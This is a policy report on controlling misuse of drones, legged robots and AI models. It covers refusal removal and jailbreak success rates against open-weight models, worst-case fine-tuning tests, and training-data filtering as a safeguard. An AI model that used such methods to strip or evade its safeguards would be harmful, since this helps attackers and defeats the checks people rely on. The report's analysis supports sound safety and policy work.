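If Anthropic had instead published the model's weights on 9 June, thousands of people could have had a copy by the time the letter arrived three days later. A 500-gigabyte file, enough for a trillion weights, takes about 67 minutes to download on a one-gigabit connection. Anthropic could have taken down its own page and asked other sites to do the same, but the copies would have kept working without any contact with the company. Nobody would have had a list of who held them, and any new filter would have been optional. The weights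 would probably also have been outside the export rules under the published exclusion.

Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, usually publishes its models' weights. Lutnick had no comparable way to withdraw Kimi K2.7.

Even a hosted model can't be recalled completely. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to find a software flaw between 9 and 12 June still knew about it on the 13th, and switching off the servers doesn't disable any stolen copies of the weights. The order also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws.

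Foreign customers learned that Washington could take away a hosted American model without warning. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that this gives other countries a strong reason to build their own models or rely on less restrictive suppliers. Foreign companies can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where a letter to the developer cannot cut off their access. Frequent use of such letters could therefore push customers towards the models that governments are least able to control.

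## Building limits into the product

A developer can withdraw a hosted model when told to by letter, but it can't withdraw a drone or a model file that a customer already has. Any limits on those products must therefore be built in before the customer gets them.

The test of a built-in limit is whether it still works when an owner who has the device or model file tries to remove it. Limits that fail this test can still be useful. Airport warnings, for example, prevent accidents because most drone pilots do not want to hit an aeroplane. But a person who weaponizes a product has already decided to ignore the maker's wishes, and often has time, tools and help from strangers online.

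### No-fly zones and identification signals

Geofencing software stops a drone, or warns its pilot, near places where the drone should not fly. Fortune (2015) described a DJI quadcopter that compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones. The app warned the pilot near a zone, and the software kept the drone out. DJI started with airports in 2013 and added more zones in 2015 and 2016, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*.

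DJI also tried geofencing against Islamic State. In early 2017, while the group was dropping munitions on Mosul from quadcopters, the company added zones covering much of Iraq and Syria. The attacks continued for months and faded only as the group lost territory, so the zones don't seem to have made much difference.

A geofence restricts everyone in the area it covers. When Ukraine asked DJI in March 2022 to ground the Russian army's drones, the company offered to geofence the whole country if the government formally requested it. It warned that the fence would apply to all DJI drones in Ukraine except those whose owners did not install the update. Ukraine's army also depended on DJI drones, so the offer was of little use.

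Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity and position by radio as it flies, along with the position of the pilot or the take-off point, so police with a receiver can find the pilot. It doesn't restrict the drone itself. American authorities began enforcing a requirement for it in March 2024, but the smallest drones are largely exempt. Engadget notes that users can switch the signal off on models under 250 grams.

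DJI drones broadcast a signal that includes the pilot's position, and from 2017 the company sold police forces and airports a receiver for it called AeroScope. An enemy with a receiver can use the signal to shell the pilot, and Ukrainian officials complained in 2022 that Russian forces were doing so. DJI first said that the signal was encrypted and later conceded that it was not. In 2023 researchers in Germany showed that ordinary radio equipment could read it. The risk of being located gave soldiers on both sides a much stronger reason to remove DJI's software than its restrictions on flying near airports did.

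### DJI's switch to warnings

In January 2025 DJI announced that its apps in the United States would stop enforcing no-fly zones. From 13 January they would show official data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead of DJI's own map. The old no-fly zones became "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them fly on. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries during 2024.

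DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for the flight and that the app should reflect this. It said that when it introduced geofencing in 2013, formal rules were sparse and few people knew them. Regulators have since drawn their own maps and begun to enforce them, and remote identification makes offenders easier to find. DJI also stressed that it had intended geofencing only to prevent unintentional flights into restricted areas.

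Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, criticised the change, and he has a point where accidents are concerned. The old system would have blocked a careless pilot who ignored a warning. The remaining safeguard is also weakest for the drones that careless beginners tend to buy. Engadget reported that a DJI drone of under 250 grams damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting the Los Angeles wildfires that month and put it temporarily out of service. The FBI had to look for the pilot by other means because the drone may not have been transmitting. But the collision happened a few days before the change took effect, so the enforced zones had not prevented it.

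The change matters less for weaponization, because the people who arm drones were already flying without geofences. It did remove an obstacle for the least capable attacker, someone who wants to fly a new drone into a crowded stadium and doesn't know how to bypass a geofence.

### Altered firmware at the front

Both armies in Ukraine fly DJI drones whose firmware (the software built into the device) has been altered to remove no-fly zones and height limits and to hide the pilot's position. The best-known Russian version, called 1001, comes from a volunteer group that supplies technicians with terminals for installing it. The group says it has put the firmware on well over 100,000 drones. In July 2025 the developers reported that unknown attackers had broken into the servers that distribute it, but said that drones already running it were unaffected.

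Removing DJI's limits took expertise, but once one skilled team had done it, other soldiers needed only a copy of the modified software and a technician to install it. DJI could fix the vulnerability in its next update, but an army can keep using the old version.

FPV drones don't have these limits. The workshops that assemble them load free flight software that anyone may read and change, so no single maker could add a lasting geofence. ArduPilot, one such program, guided the Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Maker-imposed limits therefore cover only finished camera drones, and they have a poor record even on those.

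### Locks, accounts and shutdown switches on robots

Makers of legged robots can lock some functions in software. Boston Dynamics ties certain features of Spot, such as programmed dance routines, to a permission file for each robot's serial number. Unitree reserves most programming access on its Go2 for a more expensive version. That lock mainly protects Unitree's prices, and hobbyists have removed it on some of the cheaper robots.

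Many products also require the buyer to open an account before first use. This gives the maker a name and e-mail address for whoever activated the robot, which is useful to investigators later. But the account requirement is about as strong a check as the seller's screening of buyers, since a front company can open an account and then hand the robot over.

A remote shutdown switch is more powerful. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken almost $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. Some of the harvesters turned up in Chechnya, over 1,000 km away, but would not start because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source thought the thieves had found people to try to get round the lock. Even so, the machines were useless to them for a while, and that delay matters because harvesters are only valuable at harvest time.

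A shutdown switch needs a permanent way into the machine that its owner doesn't control, and other people may find it. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre described a remote-access service that Unitree had installed, without telling buyers, on its Go1 robot dogs, a model that US Marines had armed in an exercise. Anyone with the service's management key could find connected robots, look through their cameras and take control of them. The researchers obtained a key and found a list of about 1,900 robots, some at American universities. Unitree said that hackers had obtained the key illegally, and it shut the service down.

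That September the same researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of newer Unitree robots, including the Go2, the B2 and the H1. Someone nearby could take over one robot and use it to infect others within radio range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. The flaw is a reason to doubt that robot makers would secure a shutdown switch well, although it did not involve one.

Remote shutdown also tends to work on civilian owners rather than military ones. An army that expects a foreign maker to interfere will keep its robots off the internet, so the switch won't reach them. A power company that keeps its inspection robots connected carries all the security risk. The switch is most useful against thieves and against careless buyers who don't know it exists, and it would probably stop working on armed groups soon after the first publicised shutdown.

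Limits on attachments are even simpler to get around, because a maker can restrict which cameras, arms and sensors the robot's computer will work with, but not what somebody straps to its back. The small robot dogs that have appeared with guns carried them on improvised mounts. A maker could go further and program a robot to sit down when the sensors in its legs register something like gunfire. No major maker is known to sell such a robot, and a determined owner could still replace the software. The feature might stop a few pranksters, but it would also make the robot sit down after other impacts, such as a dropped toolbox.

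### Why refusals come off

Developers of AI models mostly rely on refusal training. After a model has learned from an enormous collection of text, they train it further on examples of declining dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds, but most of what it learned about viruses or hacking is still in the weights, and a little more training can bring it back out.

A hosted model has the company's monitoring and filters as a second barrier, but a downloaded one does not. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) treats the removal of refusals from open models as a terrorism problem in its own right. Versions of popular open models with the refusals already removed are available for download, so a terrorist doesn't need to know how to remove them.

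Sometimes people can get past a model's safeguards without altering its file. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none worked on Claude models with safeguards in place. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But a joint British and American government evaluation, published by the US standards agency NIST, had similar results with another Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

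### Testing the worst version before release

If refusals can be removed, the developer needs to know what the model can do without them. The most thorough public attempt to find out is OpenAI's fine-tuning of its gpt-oss models before their release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker, using OpenAI's own best training methods.

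The researchers first fine-tuned the larger model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without losing its general abilities. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology. They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger threshold. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On a separate set of tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3.

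The model's hacking improved even less. The team trained it on 264 practice challenges, but the rise in its score on professional-level ones could easily have been due to chance. It had to break into simulated company networks step by step, and it failed every time unless the team gave it hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more training on hacking did not fix.

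OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed these results and agreed the model stayed below the threshold. OpenAI also asked whether the release would add anything to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. This is the foreign availability argument from the encryption era, and it has the same weakness when several companies use it at once. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly beyond the last, could reach dangerous levels without any single company taking a big step.

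OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, and its tests reflected only the fine-tuning methods available at the time. The weights are permanent but those methods improve, so an attacker in 2028 will have the same weights and better tools.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Some developers use data filtering, which means removing dangerous material before or during training, because users can't get a model to reveal something it never learned. OpenAI did a mild version of this for gpt-oss, filtering out the most hazardous text and roughly halving several biology datasets. This made no visible difference on biology tests, where the model did about as well as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Halving probably removes very few facts, since a model still learns something that appears forty times in its training data instead of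 eighty.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, went much further. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, some with the biology filtered out and some without. The filter had two stages:

- A program looked for terms from a blocklist built from biology papers. It passed about 92% of documents straight away because they contained fewer than two of the terms.
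- A small AI model then read the flagged documents and decided which to drop. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out everything flagged, between 8% and 9% of all documents.

The team used multiple-choice questions on harmless biology, as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, to measure what the models had learned. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%, so the team removed the questions that a model could answer without reading them. On a harder version, in which the model could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense.

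The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the biology text, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. An alternative method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, wore off even when the team fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. Restoring the knowledge was hardest in the filtered models in all but one of the comparisons.

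This is the best result so far for any limit on an open model, but O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Somebody who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think the real obstacle is finding good training data, since the research datasets they used cost over $200,000 to make. A state could easily pay that, but a lone attacker probably could not.

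The models were also small, with 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. A much bigger model may be able to work out missing facts from what remains, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot has tried filtering on a far larger model to limit a different danger, hacking. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of Kimi K3, and said it planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during development, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it. Some of this ability came from security material in the general training data and some from later security exercises. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

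Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had skipped the removal. Each task used a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run commands of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

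| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a Chinese rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, compared with 57 points without the removal. An attacker who downloads K3.1 Pro gets a far better hacking tool than one who downloaded K3 in the summer, and DeepSeek offers a slightly better one still. Moonshot produced these numbers on its own test, but if it had invented them to look responsible, it would presumably have reported a bigger drop.

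Neither K3.1 Pro score measures how the model would perform if someone later fine-tuned it on the missing material. This material is much easier to find than material on weapons biology, because the security industry publishes descriptions of flaws and practice exercises every day.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, which probably explains why it worked better for biology than for hacking. Facts about dangerous viruses fit that description, but hacking is largely programming used for harm. A model that can find and fix a fault in a large program already has most of what it needs to exploit one, and developers won't remove programming ability from a model they sell to programmers.

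Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a modest promise because the frontier moves quickly. Under that rule, an open model could match this autumn's best hacking model by next spring.

Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that China had proposed new export controls a week earlier. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. Moonshot must have begun training before the draft appeared, so the rules are unlikely to be the original reason it curbed the model's hacking ability. If China adopts them, they may give other Chinese developers a reason to do the same.

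### What filtering costs defenders

The usual objection to filtering is that defenders need the same knowledge. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, especially old programs that nobody has examined in years. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but agree that its abilities can help defenders. They add that defenders in Project Glasswing used a hosted model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

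The objection is strong for hacking. The test that Moonshot used measures a skill that defenders also need, since they have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it, so the removal hurt both sides about equally. Defenders who pass a company's vetting can use a hosted model instead, but that option may not be open to a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or to a hospital in a country the company doesn't serve. June's order against Anthropic also showed that hosted access can end overnight.

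In biology far fewer people need the missing knowledge, and they have other ways to get it. A vaccine researcher whose open model lacks information about a virus can include the relevant papers in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions, each paired with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well.

An attacker can also give a filtered model passages containing the information it lacks. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is true of an expert but less so of a novice, who may need help understanding the passage and planning the next step.

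How much this matters depends on what else the attacker lacks. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial struggled with the bench work even with AI help. Filtering also limits the knowledge of viruses they can get from an open model, even after its release, when nobody can recall the copies. A lack of both skill and knowledge would be much harder for a lone attacker to overcome than for a state with its own virologists, who would have little use for what an open model knows about viruses.

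## Makers' pledges, terms of sale and laws against arming robots

Pledges, contracts and laws act on the people who make or own a product, while software locks and data filters act on the product itself. The effect of a pledge, contract or law therefore depends on whom it binds and what happens to someone who disobeys. A robot maker's pledge binds only the maker, a contract also binds the buyer, and a criminal law binds everyone in its territory, including a person who bought the robot second-hand.

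### The open letter of October 2022

In 2022 several people posted videos of guns strapped to commercial robots. Crowe (2022) noted in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* that some of the robots came from companies that then signed a public letter against the practice. The six signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree.

Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* includes the full text of the pledge. Boston Dynamics and the other companies that signed it promised not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponization.

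A company could build a robot for the army from the start without breaking the letter's pledge, because that robot would not be general-purpose. It could also sell unarmed robots to soldiers. The signatories added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and policing. They made no commitment about resale, set no date for the technical features, and named nobody to check compliance or punish a breach.

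The companies also admitted that their pledge was not enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said the public had to be able to trust robots before society would accept them. That commercial motive makes the pledge more believable from a company whose customers run power stations, but it would weaken if armies became more profitable customers.

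### Unitree's signature

Unitree knew about the resale problem when it signed the pledge, because two months earlier it had faced questions about the Go1 shown with a rocket launcher near Moscow. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*, the company said its products were only for civilian use. It could not trace where the robot had come from, and it blamed resellers.

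Armed Unitree robots kept appearing after the pledge, most famously on Chinese state television during a 2024 exercise with Cambodia. *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers* (Sun, 2026) also describes a July 2025 training exercise at a vocational college in Chongqing. Students, staff and a military training team had jointly developed the exercise, which featured Unitree machines fitted with rifles and rocket launchers. The next month, Unitree replied that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun, who wants a much tougher American policy, thinks the company "isn't really lying".

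If so, Unitree kept its promise not to arm robots itself. Its record on its promise to review customers looks worse. Sun cites procurement records found by Kharon, a firm that researches companies' links to sanctioned parties. In December 2022, two months after the letter, North University of China described a purchase of Unitree equipment as intended for "weapon science and technology". Unless the university bought through a dealer, a careful review should have caught that.

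Unitree also told The Wire China in late 2025 that it had no business with military-affiliated parties, but Kharon found that the company had sold to universities that have supplied equipment to Chinese army units. Both statements can be true only if such universities do not count as military-affiliated.

Sun blames the system around the company more than the company. State designations bring tax breaks, which were worth 75.9 million yuan to Unitree in the first nine months of 2025, and universities buy robots that may end up in defence research. The tax breaks are weak evidence, since China offers similar ones to many technology firms with no connection to weapons. The university sales matter more, because research and education brought in 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the same period, so refusing every university with defence ties would mean turning away some of its best customers.

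### Companies that let customers arm their machines

Ghost Robotics took the opposite position. Its slogan, according to the ACLU of Florida, was "the warfighter's best friend". In October 2021, after the company had displayed its Vision 60 robot with a rifle, its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, told the news site TechCrunch that other firms made the weapon and that Ghost would not dictate to government customers how to use the robot. The company did restrict who could buy it, selling only to the United States and allied governments and refusing orders from Russia and China even for commercial work.

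This policy is easier to keep than the pledge, because a seller can check whether a buyer is an allied government much more easily than what a stranger will attach to a robot. It also treats arming the robot as a legitimate use, so it does not address objections to armed robots as such.

A company can drop a stricter policy. The drone maker Skydio had given people inside and outside the company the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones. In 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that writing such bans from "a Silicon Valley office" was "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about soldiers, but Skydio also supplies many American police forces. EFF took the remark as proof that whether police arm drones depends more on companies' ethics than on law.

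### What a seller can do about a breach

A term of sale is stronger than a pledge because a court can enforce it against the buyer. Boston Dynamics makes buyers of Spot agree not to use it to harm or intimidate people. After MSCHF's paintball stunt in 2021, the company pointed out that a breach voids the warranty and ends updates, servicing and repairs. According to the ACLU of Florida, it has also said that it will revoke the licence of any customer who arms a robot. These penalties are serious for a power company that needs its inspection robot for years, but they would not deter someone who needs the robot for only an afternoon.

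Unitree sells its robot dogs on vaguer terms. Buyers promise not to use them for terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". The terms do not specify whose national security they mean, and the wording closely follows China's export control law. A Chinese infantry unit with an armed robot dog could reasonably argue that it does not jeopardize national security or interests. The terms set no penalty for military use, though Unitree disclaims responsibility for the consequences.

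Another clause requires buyers to promise that no country has placed them under trade restrictions. Sun reports that at least five of Unitree's university customers are on American or Canadian export control lists. It is doubtful that the online shop's terms applied to those sales, but if they did, the universities breached this clause when they made their purchases.

Resale weakens even a well-drafted contract. A dealer might promise not to supply anyone who will arm the robot, then sell it to a student, who resells it through a classified advertisement to a stranger who has promised nothing. Unitree's terms treat anyone who uses the product as having accepted them, but a court may well hesitate to enforce terms the user never saw. The maker could sue the dealer only if the dealer broke its own promise, which it probably didn't.

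The US Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that a company cannot use its patents to control what happens to an item after selling it. The printer company Lexmark had sold toner cartridges at a discount on condition that customers did not reuse or resell them, then sued a firm that collected and refilled the empties. After the ruling, Lexmark still had its contracts with the original customers, but no patent claim against the firm.

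### Licences for open models

Developers of open-weight models try to do something similar with licences. The licence for Meta's Llama models came with a policy that barred military and warfare uses. Meta could end the licence of a user who broke the policy, and the user then had to delete the model. But Meta had no way of seeing whether users complied.

In November 2024, days after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama, Meta opened the models to American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones. Meta later extended the permission to several allied countries. Before November 2024, Llama's licence ban on military use had mostly restricted people who obey licences,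 such as American contractors, and had not stopped the Chinese researchers.

Anonymous copies are even harder to police. Meta first released Llama in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. People who downloaded them there had not agreed to any terms, so Meta would have had to rely on copyright to act against them. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers produced by a training process.

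Many developers of open models no longer try to rule out military use. The Chinese company DeepSeek ruled it out in an early licence, but in January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence. Such licences normally permit any use, because the usual definition of open source does not let a licence exclude a field of activity. Chinese military bodies that wanted DeepSeek's models that year could therefore run R1 without breaking its terms.

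### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Terms of use are easier to enforce for a hosted model, because the company can cut off a customer who breaks them. In early 2026 Anthropic clashed over its terms with the US military, which had given it a contract worth up to $200 million the previous summer.

Anthropic allowed many military uses of its Claude models, including intelligence analysis and planning. It ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk.

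The Pentagon said that it already has to obey the law and that it had no intention of doing either thing. Officials argued that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations, and that a commander in a crisis can't call a company for permission. There is a good democratic argument for this position, since voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the best current models were not reliable enough to fire weapons without human control. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone. He objected that officials had made contradictory threats, to label Anthropic a security risk and to force it to supply Claude as essential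 to national security.

Limiting the Pentagon to "lawful" uses restricts it very little in these two areas. Its main rule on autonomous weapons is an internal directive that requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, and the department can rewrite it. Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a contract with one supplier restricts only that supplier's product. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night and said it reflected the same two limits, though the agreement also allowed all lawful uses.

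Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel order under another statute. The government's lawyers also said they feared Anthropic might alter or disable its models during a war. The company replied that it could not reach a model running on the military's classified systems. Anthropic had therefore lost the main advantage of hosting there, and had to rely on the customer's promise to observe its limits.

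### The federal ban on armed drones

In the 2018 law that renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's powers, Congress banned flying a drone that carries a "dangerous weapon" without the agency's permission. The term, from an older criminal statute, covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious injury, except a small pocket knife. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000.

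That is a large fine for a hobbyist who films a drone firing a pistol, but a trivial one for somebody planning a murder. The ban also applies only to flying, so it does not prohibit building, selling or keeping an armed drone, or arming a robot that walks. In 2024 the American company Throwflame put a robot dog with a flamethrower on general sale.

Several states have gone further on drones. In the mid-2010s, for example, Nevada and Wisconsin made it a felony to fly an armed drone. Their laws do not mention legged robots, which hardly anyone could buy at the time.

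### The Massachusetts bill

A bill in Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics is based, would close most of these gaps. The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) covers any device that moves and operates at a distance from its operator, whether it flies, rolls or walks.

| | Federal law of 2018 | Massachusetts bill H.5444 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Drones | Drones and ground robots |
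| Forbidden acts | Flying one with a dangerous weapon | Making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating one with a weapon |
| Penalty for a first offence | Up to $25,000 | At least 18 months in custody, and up to 5 years |
| Main exemption | Permission from the aviation regulator | US military, National Guard, defence contractors, some police uses |
| Position | In force | Passed the House, not the Senate |

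A fourth offence would carry 10 to 15 years. The bill would also make it a crime to use even an unarmed robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone, and would let any individual harmed by a violation sue for damages and legal costs.

Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in immediate danger. They could not use one to kill a suspect, as the Dallas police did in 2016 with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. The drafting still needs work. One exemption lets police train for uses permitted by "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exemption itself, and the drafters presumably meant clauses (i) and (ii). The text also defines a weapon as a device "designed to" threaten or injure, so the seller of a flamethrower could argue that it is a tool for clearing brush.

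The bill's chief benefit would be to let prosecutors act earlier. They would need to prove only possession of the armed machine, not a plan to attack anyone, which helps when the weapon is a legally owned rifle and its owner hasn't told anyone what it is for. Franklin Observer's *Mass. House approves 'weaponized' drone bill* reports that the bill's advocate on the House floor cited a Tennessee man arrested in 2024 while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager sentenced in May for planning to bomb a Phoenix pride parade the same way. Both were already breaking laws on explosives, and the threat of another 18 months would not have deterred either of them.

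The House passed the bill on 20 May by 155 votes to 1. Boston Dynamics, the state's branch of the ACLU and the main drone industry association support it. The bill went to the Senate's budget committee on 21 May and was still there at the end of August (LegiScan, *MA H5444*, 2026). It had missed the main deadline, the end of formal sessions on 31 July. *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explains that later formal votes are possible for bills that negotiators from the two chambers are already working on, but this bill was not one of them. The Senate could still pass it in an informal session, where a single objection can stop a bill. Otherwise the sponsors must start again when a new legislature meets in January 2027.

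### Other states and the police exemption

The main dispute elsewhere is over whether such laws should cover the police. Both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted useful police work with robots, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). New York's proposal avoids that objection by exempting the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. A Montana bill from the same period would have applied to local police.

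Civil liberties groups dislike broad exemptions because police forces are the most likely domestic buyers of armed robots. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writes that no laws protect Americans from police use of such machines. This is slightly overstated, since Virginia bars its state and local agencies from deploying armed drones, but most states have no equivalent. The gap may soon matter in schools. According to EFF, a company called Campus Guardian Angel planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida this autumn that would crash into a gunman or spray an irritant. The Massachusetts bill counts irritants as weapons, so the company would need a waiver to use the spraying version there, and the bill has no obvious one for school security.

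### Import restrictions

American restrictions on foreign drones and robots often come up in the same debate, but they do not prohibit arming them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most radio-equipped products before they are sold, and it can't approve new models on its "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers a security risk.

On 22 December 2025 the commission added foreign-made drones and their critical parts. According to Mondaq, the security finding behind the decision cited large events such as the 2026 World Cup, so officials did consider attacks on crowds. But the rule depends on where a drone was made, so it doesn't cover American-made drones, which can also carry bombs.

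On 28 July 2026 the FCC also added foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids and robot dogs, to its Covered List. An FCC fact sheet (2026) applies the finding to robots from every foreign country. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* reports that the reasons included hacking and supply-chain risks. These risks are real, given the flaws that researchers have found in Unitree's robots, but they involve what an outsider might do through the machine, not what its owner intends to do with it.

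The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can exempt a product from the FCC restrictions. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) cites a Reuters report that many non-Chinese suppliers are likely to get exemptions. China's Commerce Ministry has called the policy discriminatory. The Pentagon's listing of Unitree in June is even narrower. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* describes its main effect as a ban on direct defence contracts, which leaves private buyers free to order from the company.

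Models approved before 28 July can also stay on sale, and Unitree's prospectus lists the Go2 and the B2 among them. The commission has proposed ending imports of some already approved drones that it calls "military-grade", according to Pillsbury, but the proposal does not cover robots. Americans can therefore still order a Go2, and no federal law specifically addresses mounting a rifle on it.

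## Tracing diverted goods and measuring whether a control worked

Once a control is in force, officials need to know how banned users still get the goods and whether they get fewer than they would without it. Investigators find the routes by tracing individual parts back from the battlefield, and economists use trade statistics to estimate the reduction. Most of the evidence concerns Russia, which a coalition of mostly Western countries has tried to cut off from military electronics since 2022.

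### From the wreckage to the broker

Tracing starts with a wrecked weapon. Field teams from Conflict Armament Research, the British group that examined Islamic State's munitions workshops, photograph the weapon where they find it and record the markings on each part, such as the maker's logo, the model number and any batch or serial number. They write to the maker and ask who bought the part. The maker usually names a distributor, the distributor names a customer, and the investigators keep asking until they can trace the part no further or reach a buyer with ties to the weapons programme. A government can then impose sanctions on that buyer, and the maker can stop supplying the distributor.

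*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes 2025), written jointly with Conflict Armament Research, traces two electronic parts from the same EU company that investigators found in 2024 in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. The company had legally sent both to a Hong Kong distributor, one in December 2017 and the other in April 2021. The listed customers were three wholesalers in China. One had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009. Another was a customer for parts recovered in both March and September 2024, which made it an obvious company to investigate.

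Many traces are incomplete. Conflict Armament Research sent more than 1,500 trace requests between February 2022 and April 2025, and makers often replied that no export control had covered the part when they sold it. Many of these parts are mass-produced without serial numbers, and some are counterfeit. Kyiv Post's *EU-Made Parts Found in Killer Russian Drones Despite Sanctions* describes how reporters traced a satellite-navigation receiver from the Swiss firm u-blox into Russian supply chains. The company suggested that its parts had been resold by intermediaries, smuggled, or removed from other products. In the last case, no sales record would connect the part to the drone factory.

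However, many of the traces led to the same few large distributors. A regulator could never watch every buyer of a cheap chip but may be able to watch those distributors. Some parts also have better records than others. In November 2026 the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that journalists had found SIM cards in Russian drones and traced their activation to Lithuania in 2024.
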